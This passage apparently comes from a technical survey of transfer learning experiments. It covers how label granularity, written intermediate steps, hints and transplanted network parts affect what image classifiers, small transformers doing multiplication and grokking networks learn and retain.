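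The order was reversed when the representation was frozen. A new output layer on the network pretrained on the finest labels reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the network trained on the living-thing question from the start. After ten passes of full fine-tuning, the pretrained network reached 93.4%. Its original representation was therefore not especially well suited to the coarse question, and its advantage appeared only when training could adapt that representation.

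Fine-tuning for too long reduced accuracy on new images. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the same network for 90 passes over the data, accuracy peaked early, while the learning rate was still rising. The training loss kept falling after that, so the network was overfitting.

### Biological categories, clusters and random numbers

The ImageNet experiments vary only the number of labels. To vary the kind of label, Hong and colleagues used 500,000 photographs from iNaturalist, whose labels follow biological classification. The target task was to sort the images into the 11 groups at the top of the hierarchy. They trained a ResNet-34 for 90 passes over the data on one set of source labels, then for another 90 on the 11 groups.

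Two alternatives to the biological labels were based on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, which turns each image into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm put images with similar numbers together. In one version, it clustered each of the 11 groups separately, so each cluster contained images from only one group. In the other, it clustered the whole collection, so a cluster could contain images from several groups. The experiments also used labels assigned at random.

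| Source labels | Number of labels | Error on the 11 groups |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 groups themselves | 11 | 5.25% |
| Biological categories | 13 | 5.40% |
| Biological categories | 273 | 4.83% |
| Biological categories | 1,103 | 4.79% |
| Biological categories | 6,485 | 4.84% |
| Clusters within each group | 22 | 5.14% |
| Clusters within each group | 22,528 | 5.37% |
| Clusters across the collection | 44 | 5.42% |
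| Clusters across the collection | 1,408 | 5.60% |
| Random labels | 1,408 | 6.10% |
| A separate label for every image | 500,000 | 6.54% |

The best biological labels reduced the error by 0.46 points compared with the network in the first row, which trained on the 11 groups in both stages. A network that trained on the 11 groups for only one stage had an error of 5.87%, and using it as the baseline would have made the labels' effect look more than twice as large as it was.

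Clusters within each group meet the strict definition, as the biological categories do, but they helped by at most 0.11 points. A source task can therefore be richer in the strict sense and still contribute almost nothing. Hong and colleagues tested whether uneven cluster sizes were the cause, but evening them out made no meaningful difference. They argue that the finer labels must depend on the same kinds of visible traits as the target labels, and that biological categories do this best.

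Hong and colleagues describe the results for biological labels as a U-shaped curve, in which the error rises again when labels are too fine. The evidence for this is weak in ResNet-34, where the rise from 4.79% to 4.84% is no larger than the usual variation between runs. It is clearer in the larger ResNet-50, where the error rose from 4.20% with 1,103 labels to 4.33% with 6,485, though both are still below that network's baseline of 4.43%. Giving every image its own label, or assigning labels at random, led to a higher error than a single stage of ordinary training.

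Hong and colleagues also divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet1k into 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 smaller ones. No division beat the baseline error of 23.28%, and splitting each class in two at random gave the same error as splitting it by CLIP clusters, 23.4%. They attribute this to the small number of images per label, which is around 150 with 8,000 labels. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 6,485 biological categories had only about 77 images each and still helped. The clusters may have been poor labels, as they were on iNaturalist.

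### Why coarser classes cost so little in 2016

An older experiment seems to contradict the large differences on ImageNet. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) merged the 1,000 ImageNet classes into broader ones while keeping all 1.2 million images in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on each version and then fine-tuned it for other tasks, including detecting 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL photographs and recognising 397 kinds of scene in the SUN collection.

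| Source labels | Object detection (average precision) | Scene recognition (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2% |
| 127 classes | 55.5 | 48.7% |
| None (random starting weights) | 41.3 | 30.0% |

Pretraining on 127 classes gave about 84% of the benefit of pretraining on 1,000, for both detection and scene recognition. Using 486 classes instead of 1,000 lowered detection by 1.7 points and scene recognition by 0.8, but improved human action recognition by 0.6. Huh and colleagues concluded that fine distinctions are only marginally helpful for learning features that transfer.

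Differences in design help explain the contrast. The other study's finest source task had 1,000 labels, while Hong and colleagues used up to 21,843. Its target tasks also did not require the distinctions that were lost when labels were merged. A network that has never had to separate two breeds of dog can still detect dogs, but it is at a disadvantage on ImageNet1k, where many breeds are separate classes. When Hong and colleagues chose target tasks that did not require the fine distinctions, the effects were also small, at 1.34 points for living things and 0.46 for iNaturalist. The two sets of results are compatible if coarse pretraining mainly hurts performance on tasks that require the missing detail.

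Huh and colleagues suspected that their tests were too lenient and suggested much less fine-tuning or none. The frozen networks in the ImageNet21k experiment are close to such a test, and there the difference between the finest and coarsest labels was 24 points instead of 10.

Pretraining on extra classes can also lower accuracy. In one experiment, ImageNet was divided into 522 classes of mostly inanimate objects and 478 of mostly living things. A network trained only on the 522 classes reached 53.2% accuracy on them, while one pretrained on all 1,000 and then fine-tuned on the 522 reached 52.1%, although it had seen more images and labels. When the classes were divided at random, so that both halves contained similar things, pretraining on all 1,000 improved accuracy.

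These experiments all date from 2016 to 2024, and ViT-B/16 is an early vision transformer, so the size of the effect may well differ in current vision models.

### How much detail coarse labels leave out

The accuracies don't measure what the networks represent. A direct test is to train a network on coarse labels only and look for fine categories in its activations. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning with Fine-grained Patterns*, did this with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five, such as five kinds of flower. They trained a ResNet-18 on the superclasses and compared images by their activations just before the output layer. For each test image, they found the most similar other image and checked whether the two belonged to the same fine class.

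They did in 37% of cases, compared with 72% for a network trained on the 100 fine classes. Xu and colleagues concluded that coarse training neglects fine patterns, and pointed out that the coarse labels don't prevent this. A network can give a husky and a poodle identical activations and still classify both correctly as dogs.

However, the activations still contained some information about fine classes. The most similar image belonged to the right superclass in 81% of cases. If the activations contained nothing about fine classes, about a fifth of those images would match the fine class by chance, or 16% of the total. The actual figure was more than twice that.

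Giving every image its own label did much worse than either, with 14% accuracy on the fine classes. Training on the superclasses and the individual labels together raised this to 57%, and also raised accuracy on the superclasses slightly, from 85.6% to 86.3%. The superclass labels keep related images close together, while the individual labels force the network to learn detail.

Xu and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the neglect looked complete. Each image contained one of 32 large colour patches and one of 128 small ones, chosen independently. In maps of where activations were strongest, a network trained to name the large patch responded to that patch and not the small one, while a network trained to name the small patch did the opposite. This case falls outside the strict definition because neither patch determines the other, whereas a breed determines its species.

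### Fine structure in a network that saw five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs by index number: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels well past the point where it made no errors on the training images.

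Earlier research had found that such long training produces "neural collapse", in which all training images with the same label end up with nearly the same activations in the last layer. One measure of it is

NC₁ = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where C is the number of labels, Σ_W describes how activations scatter around the average for their label, and Σ_B describes how those averages scatter around the overall average. The symbol ⁺ marks a kind of matrix inverse, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries, so NC₁ is roughly the spread within labels divided by the spread between them. It went towards zero for the five merged labels, as the theory of neural collapse predicts.

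The ratio of the spread within labels to the distance between them can be near zero even when the images under one label form distinct clusters. Suppose the averages for two labels are 100 units apart, and the images under one label form two tight clusters 1 unit apart. The spread within that label is comparatively tiny, but an algorithm that looks only at that label can easily separate the clusters. Yang and colleagues found that airplanes and dogs formed separate clusters within their merged label, as did cats and ships within theirs, and that the clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

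To measure how much information had survived, the researchers reduced the activations to two dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to find two clusters within each merged label. They then trained a new output layer using the resulting ten clusters as labels. With this layer, the network classified more than 93% of test images into the correct original class, nearly as many as when it is trained on all ten original labels. The researchers did not need the original labels for the clustering, but they did have to specify that each merged label contained two classes.

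The clusters for the original ten classes also appeared early in training, before the five merged labels dominated. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues split each class at random into two labels, the activations first formed ten clusters that matched the real classes, and later twenty that matched the arbitrary labels. This may be why random labels were harmful on iNaturalist, since a network that keeps training on them has to separate images that don't differ in any useful way.

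### Do the two findings conflict?

Xu and colleagues merged five kinds of flower under one label. Flowers have much in common, so a network can learn their shared traits and largely ignore the rest. Yang and colleagues merged airplanes with dogs, which have almost nothing in common. With no common feature to use as a shortcut, the network has to recognise each of them before it can give both the same label. The tests also differed in difficulty, because the networks had to separate five classes within each label in Xu and colleagues' experiment and only two in Yang and colleagues'.

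The findings are therefore compatible, and other experiments fall between them. Huh and colleagues used the activations of a network trained on 127 classes to match similar images. Its accuracy on fine classes it had never trained on was only about 15% lower than that of a network trained on all 1,000. In the ImageNet21k experiment, the frozen network trained on just 38 labels still supported 57% accuracy across 1,000 classes. Coarse training weakens fine detail without erasing it, and the loss appears greater when the merged classes resemble one another. Hong and colleagues' theorem describes an extreme case in which the response to rare features vanishes.

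A model trained from scratch on coarse labels may already contain much of the fine information. Finding breed information in a transferred model's activations with a probe is therefore weak evidence that it came from pretraining on fine labels, unless the same probe does worse on the model trained from scratch.

Huh and colleagues found that networks trained on finer classes had more zero activations in a late layer. These networks also learned some coarse categories without being given them. When they misidentified a dog, they tended to label it as another breed, but their mistakes on musical instruments and buildings, whose subclasses look less alike, were less likely to stay within the category.

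One of Xu and colleagues' experiments used a network trained on fine labels and then on coarse ones. Their dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds was small, so they started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose classes include many breeds. They then fine-tuned it for 30 passes through the data using only the labels "cat" and "dog". It reached 99.6% accuracy, and for 85% of images, the image with the most similar activations was still of the same breed, compared with 92% when they fine-tuned on breed labels instead. They did not test the network before fine-tuning or train one from scratch, so the experiment can't separate what ImageNet contributed from what the cat and dog labels preserved. It also doesn't show whether the network used breed information to tell cats from dogs.

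## Arithmetic networks trained with written steps before answers alone

Researchers can list every intermediate quantity that a correct answer to a multiplication problem depends on, whereas it is hard to say which features a photograph classifier needs or is missing. They can then look for those quantities in a network's activations. They can also put them in the training data as written steps before the answer, which makes the source task richer in the strict sense.

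Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison of mechanisms in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained two copies of a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. One learned to write out its working, which they gradually removed, while the other trained only on answers. The first learned to multiply perfectly, but the second almost never got a whole product right.

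### What each digit of a product depends on

In 47 × 86, the units column has one product, 7 × 6 = 42, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 4. The tens column has two products plus that carry, 24 + 56 + 4 = 84, which gives the digit 4 and a carry of 8. The hundreds column is 32 + 8 = 40, which gives the first two digits of the answer, 4042.

In general, number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and write a and b for the digits of the two inputs. Then

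t_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i·b_j + r_{k−1}

c_k = t_k mod 10 and r_k = ⌊t_k / 10⌋,

where c_k is the answer digit, r_k is the carry to the next column, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The column total t_k, which Bai and colleagues call the running sum, is 42, then 84, then 40 in the example. Its last digit is the answer digit and the rest is the carry, so a network that has computed t_k needs nothing else from the lower columns.

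The tens digit of 4042 depends on all four input digits. When the inputs have four digits each, the fourth answer digit from the right depends on all eight input digits, through four products in its own column and six in the columns to its right. Because of carries, a small change in an input can also alter many digits of the answer. Replacing 86 with 85 in the example changes every digit, from 4042 to 3995.

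The digits at the two ends are easier to compute than the middle ones because they have shortcuts. The units digit needs only one product, and the first digit usually follows from the first few digits of the inputs. For instance, any number from 8300 to 8399 times any number from 5000 to 5099 gives a product that starts with 4.

### Withdrawing the written steps

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input for the next. Written steps, known as a chain of thought, therefore serve as a scratchpad when the model answers. They also give it more to learn from during training. Implicit chain of thought keeps only the training benefit, because the model answers without writing the steps.

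The first version of the method used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher network to write out the steps and recorded some of its activations as it did so. A student network learned to produce the answer from those activations, and a third network, the emulator, learned to predict them from the problem alone. They then joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on final answers. With GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on five-digit multiplication was 2% after training on answers alone and 96% with this method. The steps affected the final system through activations copied from a separate network, so no single network was trained first on written steps and then on answers alone.

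The later version is much closer to that. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a single network on the full text and then deleted the steps from the beginning. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 and 360. All numbers appear with the units digit first, which suits the direction of the carries, so the network first learns to write "84+063=804". At the next stage it has to write "4+063=804", then "+063=804", and so on until only "804" is left. If z₁ to z_m are the tokens of the steps, y is the answer and x is the problem, the loss after s deletions is

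−log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x).

Each stage's text contains all of the next stage's text, so the stages run from the most informative task to the target task. Each stage after the first starts from the weights learned in the previous one.

The table gives the share of products that GPT-2 Small got entirely right.

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, written out in use as well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
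| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Distillation | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Steps withdrawn gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The gradual method is fragile. Every deletion changes the task abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the training algorithm's running statistics each time. About 2% of the time, they also deleted more tokens than the schedule required, to prepare the network for the next stage. When they left out either measure, accuracy on seven-digit problems collapsed and did not fully recover. Training also failed when they deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, and deleting from the end of the steps worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. On nine-digit problems, one of two runs failed to learn the task, though they differed only in their random seed.

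### The same small transformer, trained two ways

Bai and colleagues started both of their networks from random weights because GPT-2 had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text, which made it poorly suited to comparing training histories. Each network had two layers with four attention heads per layer, the smallest design in which withdrawing the written steps worked. Four-digit multiplication was the simplest version of the task in which this method worked and direct training failed.

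A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. In each layer, attention heads first bring in information from the current and earlier positions. Each head gives these positions weights that add up to 1 and outputs a weighted average of the information from them. A head "attends to" the positions with large weights. A small feedforward network then transforms the result separately at each position.

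Both networks trained on the same 80,800 problems. For 8331 × 5015, the steps list what each digit of the second number contributes (41,655, then 83,310, then 0, then 41,655,000), with subtotals, and the final answer is 41,779,965. To train the transferred model, Bai and colleagues deleted eight tokens of the steps after each pass through the data. After 13 passes, it answered all 1,000 test problems correctly with no steps.

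The model trained from scratch on answers alone got about 1% of products right and about 81% of individual digits. It did no better after 60 passes. Its accuracy was equally low on the training problems, so it had failed to fit them, not just to generalise from them. A larger network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer also got only 1% of products right.

Direct training doesn't always fail. GPT-2 Small, already pretrained on ordinary text, reached 29% when trained on answers alone with ten times as many problems. Deng and colleagues also cite MathGLM, a model with two billion weights that reached 95% on four-digit multiplication without written steps, helped by training data that mixed easier and harder arithmetic.

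### Inside the network that multiplies

Bai and colleagues first tested which input digits affect which answer digits. They replaced one input digit at random and measured the change in the logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities) for each answer digit. They repeated this on 1,000 problems for each pair of input and answer positions. In the transferred model, the effects matched the rules of multiplication, including the effects of low input digits on the middle digits of the answer. In the model trained from scratch, many of these long-range effects were missing.

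This result provides little evidence about the network's internal mechanism because it covers only inputs and outputs. A network that ignores some of the digits a middle column depends on will get that column wrong, so the test mostly adds detail about the failure.

In the second test, Bai and colleagues trained a linear probe at each answer position to read the column total from the hidden state in the second layer, just after the attention heads. On 47 × 86, a perfect probe would output 84 at the tens digit. The error was much lower in the transferred model for all five columns they tested, from the third to the seventh. The column total is therefore present in that network in a simple form, though this test does not show whether the network uses it.

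The attention patterns suggest that the transferred model gathers the digits in two steps. In the first layer, each head attends to only two digits, one from each input, and different positions in the text hold different pairs. In the second layer, the heads at an answer position attend to the few earlier positions that hold the pairs needed for that answer digit.

The column for the answer's hundreds digit, c₂, contains the products a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. At the position of b₀, first-layer heads attend to a₂ and b₀. At the position of b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂. Two more pairs, needed for the carry, are available at the position of the answer's units digit. When the network is about to produce c₂, two second-layer heads attend to a few positions, including these three. The attention pattern resembles a tree, with c₂ at the root and the input digits at the leaves.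 Bai and colleagues describe this process as caching the partial products and retrieving them later.

They found the tree by averaging attention patterns over 1,000 test problems, and they report no experiment in which they disabled a head or patched its output. The pattern matches what multiplication requires so closely that it is unlikely to be an accident, but an intervention would provide stronger evidence.

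### Pairs of digits as sums, and digits as waves

Attention heads can only average, so a head can't multiply 7 by 6. Suppose it gives 70% of its weight to the 7 and 30% to the 6. Its output is then

0.7·A₇ + 0.3·B₆,

where A₇ and B₆ are the vectors that the head produces for the two digits. Ten possible values for each digit give 100 possible outputs. In a plot, these form ten clusters of ten points, and each cluster is a smaller copy of the whole arrangement. Mathematicians call the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from another a Minkowski sum, and Bai and colleagues found such nested clusters in the outputs of the transferred model's heads.

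The sum identifies the pair (7, 6) but isn't yet their product, 42. A later nonlinear step has to compute the product, and Bai and colleagues don't trace that step in their analysis, which they call partial. Any head that divides its attention between two digits produces nested clusters, so the clusters add little to the evidence from the attention patterns.

The last difference concerns how the network encodes single digits. A Fourier basis describes a pattern as a sum of waves. Bai and colleagues took the values that a network assigns to the digits 0 to 9 and fitted them with six functions of the digit n:

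1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ.

The last of these is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. The six functions explained a median of 99% of the variation between digits in the transferred model's final hidden states, 95% in the output weights of the last feedforward network, and 84% in the vectors that represent digits at the input. Six functions would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers on average, so the 84% is much less striking than the 99%.

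In three dimensions, the final hidden states form a prism with a pentagon at each end. One pentagon contains the even digits and the other the odd ones, and each digit is directly across from the one that differs from it by 5. The same plot for the model trained from scratch shows no obvious pattern.

The prism may not be a result of training on written steps, because networks that never trained on steps also develop Fourier features, including the modular-addition network mentioned earlier. It may just be a good way to represent digits, which a network finds whenever it learns the task. The same doubt applies to every difference in this comparison, because only one of the two networks can multiply.

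### Where direct training stops

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss for each answer digit. The model trained from scratch quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the fourth through seventh digits from the right. By then, all the remaining error came from these digits, so they drove every weight change, but their loss stayed flat. The 12-layer network stopped improving in the same way.

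Bai and colleagues interpret this as a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. A partly built tree would explain it, because a head that fetches one correct pair of digits for a middle column helps little if the other pairs and the carry are missing. The last digit of that column's total is still almost unpredictable, so training would do little to preserve the head. The loss curves can't establish that this is a local optimum, since training can also stall on a long, nearly flat stretch that eventually ends.

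Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, found a similar order of learning in the easier task of multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit. Their networks first learned products without carries, then products that create a carry, and then how to add a carry. They improved last on cases where an incoming carry helps produce another carry. Writing the answer with the units digit first raised accuracy from 90.1% to 99.3% in a network with four heads, because each digit could then build on the lower ones. Bai and colleagues already used this digit order, so it is not enough for four-digit numbers.

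### Supplying the column totals directly

If direct training fails because nothing leads the network to compute column totals, then training it to compute them should be enough. Bai and colleagues tested this by attaching a linear probe to each of two heads in the second layer and adding the probes' errors to the loss:

L = L_answer + λ · average of (predicted t_k − true t_k)²,

where the average runs over the two heads and the eight answer digits, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. Unlike an ordinary probe, which leaves the network as it is, this one changes the weights below it. The two-layer network now reached 99% accuracy without ever training on written steps. It learned the outer digits first and then most of the middle ones, and it learned the sixth from the right last.

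This network also attends to pairs of digits in the first layer, in a tree much like the transferred model's, but one of its second-layer heads differs. That head attends simultaneously to all the input digits that matter for the current answer digit.

The column totals are more informative than the answer in the strict sense, since 43 × 94 is also 4042 but has totals of 12, 44 and 40. They also contain different information from the written steps, which multiply the whole first number by one digit at a time, as people do on paper, while the totals combine digit pairs column by column. Both led to much the same tree, so the tree is probably not a copy of the steps' layout.

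The extra loss applied alongside the answers throughout training, so this network did not train on a richer task before a narrower one. Its success suggests that the intermediate information matters more than the order in which the network receives it. Bai and colleagues did not test a third version, with the extra loss applied only at the beginning. They also did not train the probes on an irrelevant target, which would have shown whether any additional task would help.

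Multiplication is also a special case for studying what a network keeps from its source task, because a network can't multiply without computing carries in some form, whereas it can tell dogs from cats without identifying breeds. The transferred model kept its tree after the written steps were removed, but it still needed the tree to produce the answers. The experiment therefore shows how a richer source task can help a network acquire a mechanism, but not whether a network keeps a mechanism that the target task doesn't require.

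### Learning to multiply from answers alone

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) weakens the case that a network of this kind needs intermediate information. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplication problems, using answers only. It got 1% of products right with the digits written in the usual way. With a space between all the digits, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The middle digits again lagged behind the others, but this time they did improve.

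A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces, the hidden state at one digit has to both represent that digit and prepare the next. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space helps by providing a position where the hidden state only has to prepare the next digit. They have not yet distinguished this from other explanations, such as the extra computation that additional positions allow, and they trained the version without spaces only once.

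In the middle layers, the hidden states at the space before each answer digit form a ring, and the position around the ring corresponds to the size of the carry. Patching activations between problems with the same sum of products in a column but different carries tests whether the network uses this ring. If the sum is 60 and the carry is 10, the total is 70 and the digit is 0. Patching in a hidden state from a problem with a carry of 5 should change the digit to 5. For the fourth digit from the right, patching this one position after the fifth of the six layers produced the expected digit in 84% of cases. In some other columns, patching one position had only a partial effect, because the network first assembles the carry at the neighbouring space.

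Since the paired problems have the same sum of products, the patched state could contain either the carry or the whole column total. Bai and colleagues found the total with their probes, so the two networks may represent much the same thing despite their different training. The networks also differ in depth, amount of data and digit order, and Satariyan and colleagues deliberately included many problems with a lot of carries. A better way to test the effect of the written steps would be to train the spaced network with and without them and compare two circuits that work. Satariyan and colleagues did train a version with steps, which reached 100%, but they analysed only the networks trained on answers alone.

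Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependency in multiplication comes from how the problem is laid out and how the network is designed. Wei writes the numbers in binary and places the product of every pair of digits in a grid. A simple rule then moves the products along diagonals and passes on the carries, and each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 weights learned this rule from numbers of two to six binary digits. When applied repeatedly, the network solved every test problem correctly, with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits.

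However, this network was trained on more than answers. Its input already contained the partial products, and each training example was a single step with the correct next grid as the target. The experiment supports Wei's point about layout, but it also fits the view that intermediate information makes multiplication learnable. But such information isn't always enough. Five other designs, including transformers, learned to predict single steps perfectly from the same data and still failed on longer numbers, where small errors built up or the learned rule no longer fitted the larger grid.

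### An early experiment with three shapes

The idea of teaching a network intermediate concepts is much older than work on language models. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) designed a puzzle that seems easy for people, but every standard learning method they tried did no better than chance on it. Each 64 × 64-pixel black-and-white image contains three pentominoes, which are shapes made of five squares. They vary in size and rotation, and each lies in its own block of an 8 × 8 grid. The network has to determine whether all three are the same shape.

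Their solution was a two-part network. The first part processes each of the 64 blocks separately and produces 11 numbers per block, and the second part combines these into a yes or no. In the version with hints, the first part trains on labels that name the shape in each block or mark the block as empty, and the second part then trains on the yes-or-no question. The hints determine the final answer, so they are more informative in the strict sense. The table gives the test errors that Gülçehre and Bengio reported in the 2016 journal version of *Knowledge Matters*. Guessing would give an error of about 50%.

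| Network | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

The two-part structure helped on its own, but the hints helped far more. Without hints, extensive tuning reduced the error to 6.7%. Pretraining the first part to reconstruct image patches, without labels, left the error near 50%. That source task is richer only in the loose sense, and it did not train the network to treat a rotated shape and an upright one as the same.

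Gülçehre and Bengio also separated the hints from the target task in time, which Bai and colleagues did not do with their column totals. They trained the network with hints for a single pass through 40,000 images, then on yes-or-no labels alone. Its test error was 39% after the first pass and zero by the 18th pass without hints. The same network trained without hints from the start did not generalise as well. In another experiment, they trained on the hints and the final question together, with the hints given less weight over time, which also sped up learning and reduced overfitting. They measured only errors in these tests, so it is unclear whether the 11 numbers for each block still identified shapes once the hints had stopped.

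Five years later, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) showed in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* that the hints were unnecessary. They trained an ordinary five-layer network on yes-or-no labels alone. It had 98.5% fewer weights than the earlier network and used newer techniques for setting the starting weights, scaling the activations and adjusting the step size. Its error was 1% with the original 80,000 images, and it solved the puzzle completely with 486,000. Even their copy of the old network began to make progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data, so its apparent inability to learn was at least partly very slow training.

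## Small networks that inherit parts trained on another task

Fine-tuning a whole network makes it hard to tell which parts matter, because nearly every part comes from the source task. Experimenters can narrow this down with a transplant. They train one network on the source task, copy chosen weights into a second network, randomize that network's other weights, and train it on the target task. The copied part can be a whole small network, the attention layers alone (as in some studies of language models), or the embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers.

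An experimenter can let the copied weights change during training and measure how much of what they encoded remains. Freezing the weights preserves them, so the experiment instead tests whether the new parts can learn to work with them.

### A board-game network inside a larger one

In Domineering, two players take turns placing dominoes on a board, one vertically and the other horizontally, and the first player who can't move loses. A researcher used this game, on a 16 × 16 board, to test whether a large network keeps a representation that it inherits from a small one. The researcher published the results in a forum post, without peer review.

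The small network learned to predict the value of each position, the move to play, and a count for each of the board's 16 blocks of 4 × 4 squares. The count is the number of legal vertical moves in a block minus the number of legal horizontal ones. The large network trained only on values and moves, so the small network's source task is strictly richer than the large network's target task.

The researcher copied the small network into the first three layers of the large one. Those layers also had extra attention heads and units, which would normally add random numbers to the hidden state and scramble the input to the copied parts. The researcher set the output weights of all the extra parts to zero so that they initially added nothing to the hidden state. At the start of training, the first three layers therefore computed exactly what the small network had computed.

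The extra parts can still learn. The update to v is proportional to h, which is usually not zero, so v changes at the first step. The update to the unit's input weights is proportional to v, so those weights start to change one step later.

For comparison, the researcher trained a large network from random weights and another that inherited a small network trained without the regional counts. The researcher trained each version with three random seeds. Both kinds of network with inherited parts learned faster than the one that started from random weights, which is unsurprising because part of each had already been trained.

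A linear probe after the third layer was then used to predict the regional counts. At the end of training, it explained about 33% of their variance in networks that had inherited a part trained with the counts, about 28% in networks that had started from random weights, and even less in networks that had inherited a part trained without the counts. Both groups with inherited parts had a similar head start, so the head start alone can't explain the first group's higher score.

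However, the gap shrank throughout training, and the researcher could not establish whether it would eventually close. Two curves fitted the data about equally well, but the gap disappears in one and partly remains in the other. The researcher guessed that it would settle slightly above four percentage points.

Unlike the multiplication experiments, this one tests whether a network keeps information it doesn't need, since it can choose good moves without knowing the exact counts. The small network had to encode the counts well enough to report them, so a probe score of 33% suggests that most of that encoding was lost. The rest may have been unused, and further training might have erased it. The researcher did not test whether the large network used the remaining encoding, and a probe score does not measure this.

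### Adding on a clock face

Modular arithmetic is a better setting for transplants because researchers know roughly how a trained network does it. Numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Nine hours after seven o'clock is four o'clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 mod 12. Experimenters usually replace 12 with a prime number such as 97, which gives 97² = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. They train a network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, for example, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) train on 30% of the pairs.

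A small transformer soon gets all the training pairs right but almost none of the pairs it wasn't trained on, so it has memorised the answers. If training continues long enough, accuracy on the other pairs can rise to 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

A network that has grokked modular addition treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The angles add up to 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, the position of 4. As Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, the embedding represents each number a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number. The network then adds the angles using identities such as

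cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb).

The network's score for each possible answer c is a weighted sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) over several values of k. Every term is largest when c is the correct answer, but a single term can give a neighbouring answer nearly the same score. With k = 1 on the 12-hour clock, the correct answer 4 scores 1 and the wrong answer 5 scores 0.87. Adding the term for k = 5 with equal weight gives 4 a total of 2 and every other number at most 1.

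The embedding thus places the numbers on circles, and the layers between the embedding and the output (the body) combine the numbers' angles. An experimenter can transplant the embedding or the body separately.

### Frozen parts that have already generalised

Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition, subtraction or multiplication mod 97 until the models grokked. They then copied either the embedding or the body into a new network, froze the copied part, and trained the rest on another operation. They used three random seeds and up to 300,000 training steps.

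Embeddings from addition helped with subtraction, and vice versa. Embeddings from multiplication hindered both, and embeddings from addition or subtraction hindered multiplication. Some of these combinations failed even with 90% of the pairs in the training set. Networks could learn all three operations with a frozen random embedding, so an unsuitable inherited embedding was worse than a random one.

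The pattern was different for bodies. A body trained on either addition or multiplication helped with the other, but no inherited body worked for subtraction, and the body trained on subtraction didn't work for any of the three operations.

Furuta and colleagues suggest that a failed transfer may mean the two operations need different algorithms, but it may only show that fitting new parts around a frozen body is hard. The body trained on subtraction failed even when it was reused for subtraction. It had already solved that task, so it must have contained a working algorithm, but training could not find a new embedding and output layer to go with it.

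They also tried more complicated expressions. The table gives the smallest share of the pairs a network had to train on to grok.

| Target mod 97 | From scratch | Addition's embedding | Addition's body | Multiplication's embedding | Multiplication's body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | Failed | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | Failed | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | Failed | Failed | Failed |
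| a² − b² | 30% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| a³ + ab | 90% | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Transplants helped with the first two expressions and mostly hindered the others. In most rows, neither task's answer determines the other's, so the source task is not more informative than the target. The third row is an exception. Addition is strictly more informative than (a + b)³, because the sum determines its cube but the cube doesn't determine the sum (1, 35 and 61 all have a cube of 1 mod 97). Transplanting the embedding from the addition network still did not reduce the share of pairs needed, and transplanting the body prevented the network from learning the task at all.

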